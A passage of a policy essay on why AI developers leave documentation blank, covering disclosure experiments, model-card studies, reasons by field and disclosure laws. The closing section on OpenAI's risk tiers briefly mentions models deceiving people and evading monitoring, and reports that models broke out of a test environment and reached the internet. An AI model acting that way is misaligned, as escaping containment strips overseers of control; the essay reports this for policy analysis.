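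Jin and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for why receivers guess too high. Paying ten times as much did not significantly reduce receivers' losses. Doubling the range to ten numbers left the basic pattern unchanged, with an average guess of 3.42 for blanks that hid an average of 2.62. In the 2015 version of the paper, 38 people guessed the numbers they had withheld earlier, and even then their guesses were about a third of a unit too high. Another 34 played against a computer that they knew would disclose only when doing so was profitable, and their guesses barely fell. This last result suggests that readers of AI documentation may be too trusting even when they know that a company discloses only what benefits it.

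### What feedback changed

Feedback after every round made receivers much more sceptical. Over the last 15 rounds, their average guess for a blank was 1.50, compared with a true average of 1.46. Receivers in the groups without feedback still guessed 0.4 to 0.6 too high. Receivers who learned they had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time they saw a blank.

Jin and colleagues describe this as convergence to the unraveling prediction, but that description fits the receivers better than the senders. In the last five rounds, senders with feedback still withheld a third of the 2s, although there were only 36 such cases.

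General information about how senders behaved helped less. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed participants in the changing-role groups how often senders had reported and withheld each number, then let them play five more rounds. Those who had received no feedback guessed an average of 2.13 for a blank before seeing this information and 2.17 after.

The result was the opposite in the 2015 version, where the same kind of summary raised the reporting rate for 2s from 45.5% to 73.9%, and Jin and colleagues recommended it as a practical remedy. But that test had only 34 participants and compared the new rounds with the average of the previous 40, so part of the increase could reflect an existing trend. The later test was larger and compared the new rounds with the five just before them, so it deserves more weight. In the published paper, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) attribute readers'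 lack of scepticism to the absence of repeated feedback.

This is discouraging for AI documentation. Jin and colleagues contrast the crunchiness of cereal, which a buyer can judge at breakfast, with the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen, which a diner may never learn about. A developer's code example is like the cereal, since a user finds out within minutes if it is missing or broken. Bias and training data are more like the kitchen. A business may use a model for years without learning that it works badly for some customers, and if it does find out, it may not connect the problem with a section the developer left blank. Publishing fill rates is more like the general summary than the round-by-round feedback, so it may do little by itself to make readers sceptical.

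Laboratory experiments can't show how large the effect is among professional readers of system cards, who have more experience than most undergraduates. But similar errors appear outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite a study of films that studios released without first showing them to critics. These films tended to be worse, and audiences didn't fully allow for that. Users face much the same choice when a company launches a model before publishing its safety report. Brendel's *Limits of Unraveling* reviews field and laboratory studies and similarly concludes that buyers systematically fail to read silence as a sign of poor quality, while sellers mostly respond rationally.

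### How streetcar companies learned to disclose

Disclosure can still spread without a mandate when conditions are good. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, the main American financial newspaper of its day, began a quarterly supplement on streetcar companies. The companies were raising large sums from distant investors to electrify their lines, and no law required them to publish their earnings. Bourveau and colleagues followed the supplement through its first eight issues, to November 1896.

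About 75% of the companies disclosed their earnings in the first issue, and almost 100% did so by the eighth. The order in which they disclosed also matches the theory. Bourveau and colleagues ranked companies by earnings relative to invested capital, using the figures in the eighth issue, and found that the average quality of the companies that had not yet disclosed fell steadily. Each quarter, the better companies in that group began to disclose, much as developers above 50, and then above 25, do in the basic argument.

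The setting came close to meeting the assumptions. Investors could expect a company to know its own earnings. The newspaper paid for collecting the figures and worked hard to get them right. Local rivals and regulators could already see how full the streetcars were, so they would learn little from publication. Mistaken expectations were therefore the most likely reason for the early silence.

To test this explanation, Bourveau and colleagues estimated how many steps of the argument companies followed. A company that takes no steps discloses at random. One that takes a single step expects readers to treat silence as average, so on the 0–100 scale it discloses if it is above 50. With two steps the threshold falls to 25, and with three it falls to 12.5. The estimates suggest many companies took few steps at first and more in later issues. This model fitted the data better than one in which every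 company reasoned perfectly from the start, even after allowing for a common disclosure cost and changes in competition and fundraising. Bourveau and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of learning could produce a similar pattern.

The newspaper had predicted in 1894 that most companies would eventually learn how valuable investors' confidence was and that they could not win it by withholding their accounts.

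AI documentation has few of these advantages. The streetcar companies that disclosed all reported earnings, a figure investors understood and cared about. The supplement came out every three months and listed a company even when it had no earnings to print for it, so a blank appeared near rivals' numbers. Disclosure spread quickly among the companies, and withholding earnings became harder to defend with each issue. The closest equivalent in AI is the transparency index, but its latest two editions came out 19 months apart, and several companies disclosed less in the second.

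### Saying "withheld" instead of leaving a blank

A developer can also acknowledge that something is missing. In theory, the effect depends on what the developer says about the gap and whether anyone can verify that statement.

Suppose again that a fifth of developers have no information, so readers value a blank at about 31, and that the form now offers two labels, "unknown" and "withheld". If readers could catch a false "unknown", only developers who had no information would use that label, and readers would value their models at 50. Any other developer who disclosed nothing would be hiding something, and the usual unraveling would follow. If nobody could catch a false "unknown", developers whose models are worth less than 31 would use the label too, and readers would value it the same as the old blank.

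By writing "withheld" instead of leaving a blank, a developer admits that it has the information. A developer that is counting on readers to think it might not have the information should therefore prefer a blank. The label does the developer no additional harm when readers already know it has the information, as they do for the computing power used to train a flagship model. Giving a reason can also help if it persuades readers that even a developer with a good result would have withheld it. "Our contracts forbid us to describe the data" might do that, at least if readers can verify that such contracts exist.

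The laboratory game offers indirect evidence on this question. Its receivers knew that senders always had the number and left it blank deliberately, so a blank meant the same as "withheld", but they still guessed too high. Knowing that a developer has the information may therefore not be enough to make readers sceptical. However, the receivers never saw a written refusal, which might have been more noticeable than a blank.

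Smith describes a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, which found that company managers on conference calls sometimes explicitly refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and dates. They attributed this to a reluctance to reveal proprietary information, which fits the model with disclosure costs. The finding does not show whether investors would have reacted differently if the managers had avoided the subject instead.

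Jin and colleagues summarise two experiments on lying that come somewhat closer. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz let senders tell the truth, lie or pay to stay silent, and some chose silence. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters offered vague messages instead of silence. Senders with intermediate information sometimes used them, and receivers failed to draw the right conclusions. The vague messages resemble boilerplate, so this result suggests that standard wording can mislead readers even when it is literally true.

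None of these studies compares an explicit refusal with a silent omission of the same fact, so they don't show whether readers penalise one more than the other. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing people model cards that differ only in one field, which is blank, marked "unknown", marked "withheld" or marked "withheld" with a reason, and asking them to estimate the missing result.

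### Adding cards to 42 models

The best experiment on real model cards measured downloads. Liang and colleagues chose 42 Hugging Face models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. For comparison, the researchers randomly sampled 92 models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged.

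They uploaded the new cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. To stop a few very popular models from dominating the result, they measured each model's downloads relative to its own earlier average. They then calculated a difference in differences:

effect = change in models given cards − change in comparison models

Subtracting the comparison models' change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general rise in the use of the platform.

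| Batch | Models given cards | Their change in downloads (95% interval) | Comparison models' change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) | −0.2 points |
| Week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | Not significant (p = 0.30) | Positive (p = 0.01) |

In the larger batch, the cards had no visible effect. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups' changes in downloads runs from about −4 to +4 points, if the groups varied independently. In the smaller batch, the difference was statistically significant. Liang and colleagues do not state how much the comparison models' downloads changed, but the difference would be 29 points if they did not change.

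Liang and colleagues also give no combined estimate, and the result depends heavily on how the two batches are combined. Assuming no change in the second batch's comparison models, the average is about 11 points if weighted by the number of models, but about 1 point if weighted by precision, because the first batch's estimate is much more precise. Their description of the overall effect as a "moderate increase" is therefore generous.

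Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch is not very convincing, because the holiday (24 November 2022) fell within the three weeks after both uploads and the comparison models were exposed to it too. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that happened to become popular could account for much of the difference.

Even a clear increase in downloads would be weak evidence that readers penalise blanks. Each new card added a description, instructions and other sections at once, so people might have downloaded a model because they could see how to use it. A frank limitations section could also put some users off, which would hide any reward for openness. Download counts also include repeated downloads by automated systems, without anyone reading the card.

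The choice of models also makes a penalty harder to detect. All 42 were already popular despite having little or no documentation, so many of their users had evidently decided they could do without it. People who distrusted the blanks may have chosen other models long before the experiment began, and they had only three weeks to notice the change and come back.

Most importantly, a platform employee wrote the new cards, not the developers. In the unraveling argument, readers judge a developer by whether it chooses to disclose information. The developers made no such choice here, so the cards contained new information about the models but no evidence that the developers had become more willing to share it.

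## Why developers leave particular fields blank

The possible reasons for leaving a field blank don't all affect the same fields. A developer short of time will skip whatever takes longest to write. One that worries about rivals will guard its training methods but has no reason to hide its licence. Comparing these expectations with the actual blanks, and with what developers say when asked, explains some blanks fairly clearly and others poorly.

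### Effort

Liang and colleagues needed about 40 minutes for each of the 42 cards they added to Hugging Face. At that rate, writing cards for the 42,859 models that lacked one in October 2022 would have taken about 28,600 hours, or less than an hour and a half for each of the 20,455 accounts that had uploaded models by then. Forty minutes is enough time to write down what is already known about a model, but not to run new tests.

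If effort is the main reason, the hardest sections to write should be among the emptiest. The limitations section fits this pattern. Developers in Hugging Face's user research found the limitations and uses sections the most difficult, and few cards discuss limitations. Effort is a weaker explanation for the licence field, which many developers also skip even though it takes only one line.

Some developers also leave out information that they have already published elsewhere. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 model documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies for 22 items. Forty-five of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its key points. These developers didn't restate the paper's contents for a different reader, but they evidently weren't hiding them.

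Lack of time matters less if writing documentation is part of someone's job. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, covers many studies from 2018 to 2022 that found documentation missing. The main causes were that organisations didn't see why documentation mattered and gave staff little incentive to write it. Practitioners also struggled to keep documents up to date because their models changed quickly.

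The work of filling in a field is a poor explanation for why the largest companies leave some blank, because a developer that publishes a 30,000-word system card could add one line on energy use.

### What defaults do

Software can remove the effort of filling in a field. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found on Hugging Face, 374 contained the phrase "Model Trained Using AutoNLP" and 168 contained "Model Trained Using AutoTrain". These tools train a model, estimate the emissions and write part of the card. Without those 542 sections, the fill rate would have been 0.3% instead of 2.0%.

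This default worked because the software had data to report. The placeholders in Hugging Face's card template are defaults too, but the developer has to do the measuring and writing. A default also affects only the people who use the tool, and emissions figures are still rare on the platform.

Bhat and colleagues tested DocML, a tool that reminds developers what to document but leaves the writing to them. It displays the headings of a model card beside the developer's code, explains each heading and links to good examples. It also warns about empty sections before the developer exports the card. Sixteen people who had just learned about model cards corrected and completed a flawed card, then updated it for a new model. Eight of them used DocML. Three of those eight added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the people without the tool did.

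That difference could easily be luck. Suppose exactly three of the 16 people would have written about ethics with or without the tool. The chance that all three would end up in the DocML group is:

(8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (16 × 15 × 14) = 0.1

A technical fault also kept one of those three from opening DocML until the end of the second task. The reminders did not make the cards more accurate. Each group could have fixed 24 planted errors, and the group with DocML fixed nine while the other fixed ten.

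### Cards written by language models

Language models can now write an entire model card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tried this in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* with 48 popular Hugging Face models that already had long, human-written cards. They gave a language model the other files in each repository, including a research paper for 26 of the models. The language model had to fill in a standard template and write "Insufficient information" where the files held no answer.

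The generated cards were no fuller than the originals, but their blanks were in different places. Across the 32 subsections that Toma and colleagues compared, the original cards had 512 blanks out of a possible 1,536, and the generated cards had 530.

| Subsection | Blank in original cards (of 48) | Blank in generated cards (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer prepared the test data | 36 | 20 |
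| How the developer prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |
| Names of training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |

The software was good at finding technical details that developers had put in a paper or a configuration file but not in the card. It often missed the licence, probably because Hugging Face stores it in the card's metadata. Results for combinations of groups, such as older women, stayed almost entirely blank because few developers had published any.

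Most of the information in the generated cards came from the models' papers. When Toma and colleagues removed the paper from the 26 models that had one, 68% of the subsections in those models' cards were blank, compared with 35% across all 48 models when all the files were available.

A panel of other language models judged 26 of the 48 generated cards entirely correct. The other 22 averaged 1.4 faulty subsections each. About 23% of the errors were plausible guesses that the files didn't support. One card's claim about a model's language specialisation, for example, was based on the model's name. The panel checked the cards only against the files they cited, and the researchers did not confirm its verdicts by hand, so "correct" means little more than consistent with those files.

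Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, ran a larger test with 2,541 models and datasets. Ten language models wrote cards from research papers alone, and the researchers compared these with reference cards that also drew on code repositories and Hugging Face pages:

completeness = fields filled in both cards ÷ fields filled in the reference card

Average completeness was above 0.7 for explicit facts, such as model details and performance metrics, but below 0.5 for ethical considerations and maintenance. More complete cards weren't necessarily better. Gemma 3 had a completeness of 0.73 on model cards and scored 3.94 out of 5 for quality. GPT-5 Mini had a completeness of only 0.22 but scored 4.28, because the little it wrote was mostly correct.

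Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they still can't report the results of a test that nobody ran. Given the files for ParcelSort, the invented email sorter, a language model could describe the training settings and intended use very well. But if nobody had measured ParcelSort's results for each group of writers, the model could only say that the information was missing or make something up.

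Generated cards could therefore raise fill rates across Hugging Face, where most models have no card, without adding any knowledge about the models. They would still be useful because they put scattered facts in one place, and "Insufficient information" is better than a blank. But a filled limitations section would no longer show that the developer had thought about the model's limits.

### Lack of measurement

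The best evidence on unmeasured fields comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 186 reports that developers released with their models and scored each from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A 0 meant the report didn't cover the subject, and a 3 meant it gave a detailed evaluation. The researchers also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

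Developers' own reports, including some published after release, averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison favors outside evaluations because the researchers found them by searching for each subject. An outside paper that ignored bias would not have counted as a zero on bias, whereas a developer's report that ignored it did.

If developers leave fields blank because they can't measure them, subjects with established tests should have the fullest reports. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, fits this expectation. It was the most consistently covered subject, and an interviewee at a start-up said it was easier to define and measure than the others. Another interviewee, at a for-profit company, described designing new evaluation methods as "incredibly time consuming".

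But some fields became emptier after developers had shown they could fill them. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for eleven models released in the same quarter of 2025. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release. Across all developers, the decline in bias reporting is less clear, because the average score recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the data.

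Reuel and colleagues also blame a lack of reliable methods for the fact that only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned data workers. That explanation is hard to accept, because a company can find out what it pays its contractors and which countries they work in without a new research method, though it might have to ask a supplier.

Developers also choose what to measure. One interviewee said that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If a developer with that policy has no results on bias, it has chosen not to measure it.

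Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, and the researchers recruited people through their own contacts. They also showed interviewees charts of the missing reports and suggested possible barriers, including legal risk and harm to reputation. This may have shaped the answers. The interviews are good evidence that these motives exist but can't show how common they are.

### Rivals

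A company that fears helping its competitors is likely to hide how it built its model, including the architecture, computing power, mix of training data and training methods. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Because OpenAI gave both reasons for the whole list, readers can't tell which reason applied to which item.

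Companies still make this argument, as Anthropic and Google did for the 2025 transparency index. Independent experts partly accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls limits on disclosure "sometimes necessary" to protect trade secrets, but says they make independent research harder.

Competition could also explain some missing energy figures. Suppose a developer reports that training used 600,000 kWh on chips that draw 0.5 kW each. A rival can divide the energy by the power to get 1.2 million chip-hours, then estimate the computing power used for training. The rival would learn how much the developer spent on training, but not how to train an equally good model.

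Disclosures made in 2024 suggest that many blanks were not protecting valuable secrets. In their reports for that year's transparency index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators each, according to Wan and colleagues. Several disclosed their computing power and hardware for the first time. Others said that they had used no human labour to create training data, so the answer they had previously left out was simply "no". AI21 and others later withdrew some of their figures. They may have decided that the information was more sensitive than they had thought, or they may just have stopped making the effort to report it.

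Research on ordinary companies also suggests that deliberate concealment explains only some of companies' failures to disclose information. In a study of managers' quarterly earnings forecasts, something other than strategy prevented a forecast in an estimated 30–46% of cases. When nothing prevented one, managers strategically withheld it an estimated 4–21% of the time. These figures don't transfer directly to AI companies, because a developer should know how many chips it used last month, while a manager may not know what next quarter's earnings will be.

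### Lawsuits and bad publicity

A developer that fears copyright claims will probably be most reluctant to name its data sources, because plaintiffs can use that disclosure against it, as they did in *Kadrey v. Meta*. In July 2023 a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Their complaint relied on Meta's own paper about the first Llama, which had named Books3, a collection that included pirated books, as one of its sources.

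Eleven days after the authors sued, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training text only as a new mix of publicly available data. The lawsuit probably came too late to cause the vaguer wording, but Meta may have expected such claims. In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta on whether training on these authors' books was fair use, but the earlier disclosure had still helped bring about two years of litigation.

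Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled another authors' lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. The settlement concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Leaving a field blank offers only limited protection in such a lawsuit, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. But it may keep potential claimants from learning that they have a case.

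Fear of rivals is a better explanation than fear of copyright claims for why companies leave out the size and language mix of their training data. An author can't sue over the statement that a dataset holds two trillion words or is 80% English, yet most companies in the 2025 index earned no points for either item. Both fears could explain why companies don't name their data sources, and the available evidence can't separate them.

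Fear of bad publicity affects different fields, such as environmental impact and bias, and the interviews give more direct evidence of it. One person who develops evaluations at a for-profit company told Reuel and colleagues that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing to avoid looking bad. Another said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. This helps explain why reporting on bias has become vaguer at companies such as Meta. Competitors could learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a bias score, so protecting methods is an unlikely reason for the vagueness.

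Concern for reputation can also encourage testing. A university researcher in the same study said that companies focus on toxic output because it is part of how they assess corporate risk. Anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot's racist reply, but it takes many tests to show that the chatbot serves one group worse than another.

### Security

The security argument is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company finds that its model can help a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. A full account would include the prompts that worked, the step where the model helped most and the safeguards that failed. Someone planning an attack could use all of that, and the company can't take it back once it is public. Outside experts and governments can check the finding in private, so publishing every detail may add considerable risk for little gain in safety.

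Similar reasoning applies to flaws the company has not yet fixed and to the exact measures that protect a model's weights from theft. It could even apply to a bare test score, if attackers could use the score to choose a model. The case for withholding a score is weaker once the model is public, since attackers can try it themselves.

A company can withhold its test prompts and still report whether it tested for biological risk, when it did so, who checked the work and what it concluded, so security doesn't justify leaving these out. It also doesn't justify leaving out licences, carbon emissions, data workers' pay or results by demographic group. Whether it justifies withholding figures on computing power is more debatable, because publishing them could help others build powerful models faster, but companies also have a commercial reason to withhold them. There is little direct evidence of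 how often companies leave information out for security rather than commercial reasons.

OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier, released in November 2026, shows how much a company can publish on a sensitive subject. The classifier estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so OpenAI trained and tested the model through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which controls access to the data. The card still describes the architecture, intended use, training data, limitations and accuracy, with results broken down by estimated age, race and sex.

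Some of the results are damaging. The classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups, so its miss rate was about two and a half to four times as high. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) says that other developers of these classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products do better.

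Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism and liability as a major obstacle to openness within companies. They are judging from the outside, but the case makes their view plausible, since OpenAI is now the only developer with a published racial gap to criticise. Some of its competitors may never have measured theirs, because that requires test images with demographic labels and legal access to them. They could less easily claim not to have measured overall accuracy, which any company needs to know before it relies on a classifier.

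### Fear of being held to a promise

Outsiders can check whether a developer keeps a published commitment. A developer that worries about this would probably describe its models freely but avoid precise statements about what it will do, such as numerical risk thresholds, audit dates or detailed rules for a model's behaviour.

Safety frameworks fit that description because their wording is loose and they set few numerical thresholds. But a company might also avoid setting a number because it doesn't know the right one. That uncertainty doesn't explain the missing commitments on internal audits and on letting outside evaluators publish their findings, because neither depends on unsettled science.

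Rules for model behaviour offer a partial test of whether developers leave out commitments for fear of being held to them. *SpecEval* (2025), which checks whether models follow their developers' published rules, suggests that companies may have significant reasons to conceal such rules. It reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed permitted and prohibited behaviours in 2023. Six months later, when companies wrote their own transparency reports, 12 of 14 did, so whatever had held them back was not very strong. However, few published detailed rules, and an outsider needs the details to catch a model breaking them. No developer has publicly given fear of being held to a commitment as its reason for leaving one out, and few would be likely to.

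### Reasons field by field

The strength of evidence in this table refers to the reason given, not to how often the field is blank.

| Field | Best-supported reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most fields on little-used models | Effort, with little reward for it | Fairly strong: most models without cards have few users, and automatic text fills sections that developers rarely write |
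| Carbon emissions, small developers | No automatic measurement | Strong for the effect of defaults: 85% of early disclosures matched text from automated tools |
| Carbon emissions, large companies | Bad publicity and rivals | Moderate: reporting fell after companies had shown they could do it, but few interviewees explained why |
| Results by demographic group | Never measured, or bad publicity | Moderate for each, but seldom possible to tell which applies to a given developer |
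| Names of training data sources | Lawsuits and rivals | Moderate: a disclosed source became evidence in court, but the two reasons overlap |
| Size and languages of training data | Rivals | Moderate: companies say so, and copyright risk is a poor fit |
| Computing power | Rivals | Moderate: companies say so, but several published figures when asked |
| Pay and conditions of data workers | Low priority | Weak: a few interviews, and companies could look up much of the answer |
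| Methods used in dangerous-capability tests | Security | Strong argument, little direct evidence of how often it decides the matter |
| Numerical risk thresholds | Fear of being held to a promise, or no agreed method | Weak: inferred from the wording of safety frameworks |

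## Mandatory minimums: what they require and what they produce

Some developers stay silent for fear of rivals, lawsuits or bad publicity. A legal duty to disclose changes that choice, because silence then carries a legal risk too. The duty is less likely to fill a field that the developer never measured, unless the law also requires the measurement. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where companies are most secretive, and they suggest that policymakers consider intervening.

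A mandatory minimum involves six choices: which developers it covers, which fields they must fill, how specific an answer has to be, who receives it, who checks it, and what the penalty is. Specificity is easy to underrate. The developer of ParcelSort, the invented email sorter, could use boilerplate to meet a general duty to report results by group. But if the law required accuracy on at least 500 emails by people who write English as a second language, the developer would have to report a number or visibly break the law.

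### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and AB 2013, and New York's RAISE Act make these choices very differently.

| Document | Developers covered | Main contents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models, except most open-source ones | Design, size, training methods, data, computing power, energy use, test results | Regulators on request; businesses that build on the model get a shorter version |
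| EU training-data summary | Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones | Types, amounts and main sources of data | The public |
| SB 53 framework | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | How the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | The public |
| SB 53 transparency report | All frontier developers | Release date, languages, uses and restrictions; the largest developers add summaries of their risk assessments | The public |
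| AB 2013 summary | Almost anyone who offers generative AI to Californians | Twelve topics about training data | The public |
| RAISE Act framework | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 | The public |

The two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to publish anything under it. The EU duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

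The size thresholds differ widely. The Commission's guidelines treat about 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes heavier duties. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶. AI21 trained Jurassic-2 with 6 × 10²³ operations, so it would have to provide a training-data summary if it launched the model in the EU today, but SB 53's threshold is about 170 times higher than that. None of these laws would cover ParcelSort, which is neither general-purpose nor generative.

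The maximum penalties differ even more. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million. SB 53 caps the same company's fine at $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act has the same cap for a first violation and allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

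The laws also differ in who checks compliance. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models itself. In California, nobody approves a framework before a company publishes it, and only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53. New York is setting up an oversight office within its financial regulator.

### How specific the answers must be

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, includes a documentation form. The form covers many of the items that companies leave out of public reports, such as the number of parameters to two significant figures, the computing power used in training, energy use in megawatt-hours, where the data came from, and how the company looked for bias in it. But companies give this information to regulators who request it, and some of it to businesses that build on the model, so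 a company could complete the whole form without gaining any points on the transparency index.

The training-data summary is public and has its own template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". Parts of it are precise. A provider that collected data from websites must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, so website owners can check whether their domains are listed. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

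Other parts are very loose. Providers report the size of their text data only as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The 1.2 trillion tokens that AI21 once disclosed for Jurassic-2 would fall in the middle band, and so would a dataset a thousandth of that size. Providers must say whether they have licensed data from rightsholders, but they needn't name them.

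AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, give the number of data points (ranges are acceptable), and say when they collected the data and first used it. Six of the topics begin with "whether", such as whether the data includes personal information, so a yes or no is often enough.

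SB 53 sets the least specific substantive requirements. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and cybersecurity, but the law does not specify where a threshold should lie or how often to test. The company must follow the framework it writes. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments it carried out under that framework. Neither document has to mention training data, energy use or bias.

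### What companies have filed

The EU summaries have been studied most closely. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for them and graded those it found. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the count for August 2026, when the Commission's powers began. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives a larger and apparently later count of 80 summaries found and 46 models without one. The share of models with a summary was 66% in the first count and 63% in the second.

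These shares depend on AIAL's preliminary view of which models need a summary. Some of the missing summaries may exist on pages that nobody has found. AIAL's *Recommendations* asks providers to link to the summary from places where people will look, such as the README file in a model's repository. A summary published on an obscure page technically fills the field, but few readers will benefit from it.

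In August, AIAL assessed 38 summaries using the method set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Most earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. AIAL concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick" their way past the law. The grades show that the summaries are vague, but they are weaker evidence about motive, since a template with a size band that spans a 10,000-fold range encourages vague answers. AIAL also reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance and that providers risk fines.

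The summaries under AB 2013 are even vaguer. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary covers its systems together, lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. Almost any large developer could publish the same list, so by the test used earlier for model cards it is close to boilerplate. xAI's summary is similarly broad. An illustrator can't find out from it whether xAI trained Grok on a particular drawing, and the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

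### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The most prominent dispute over SB 53 is about whether OpenAI followed its own document. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, was accusing OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It names four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project reads it as committing OpenAI to place every new model in one of three tiers in each category, with safeguards to match. For loss of control, a tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations where someone has heavily prompted it to. A tier 3 model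 outperforms leading experts on most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier in any category or had sections matching the categories.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new framework explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The system cards do rate the models under the older framework. In Astra's card, OpenAI (2026) calls the model its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

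This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks. The older framework's definition of "Critical" is almost the same as tier 3 in the new one, so a reader can work out where Astra belongs. The answer doesn't work for loss of control, because the older framework doesn't assess that risk as such, according to the Midas Project. The gap also came at a bad time, after OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

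OpenAI's new framework says that the company reviews its risk tiers "for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. But the framework describes tiers for only three of the four categories, calls OpenAI's work on manipulation "exploratory", and says that OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The complaint about manipulation is therefore weak, especially as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it. The complaint about a model evading its developer's control is much stronger, because the definition includes that risk.

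OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them. The same framework serves as the public summary of its safety policy under the EU code, which calls for risk tiers but has companies report on each model privately to the AI Office. That would explain why the tiers exist and why the public has never seen one. It would not settle whether OpenAI has complied with California law, which requires a public summary of assessments made under the framework. A court would have to decide whether ratings under a different framework meet that requirement.

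OpenAI and the Midas Project had already argued in February over how the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied to a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the group's interpretation but conceded that the text was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It said that a model with high cyber risk needed extra safeguards only if it could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

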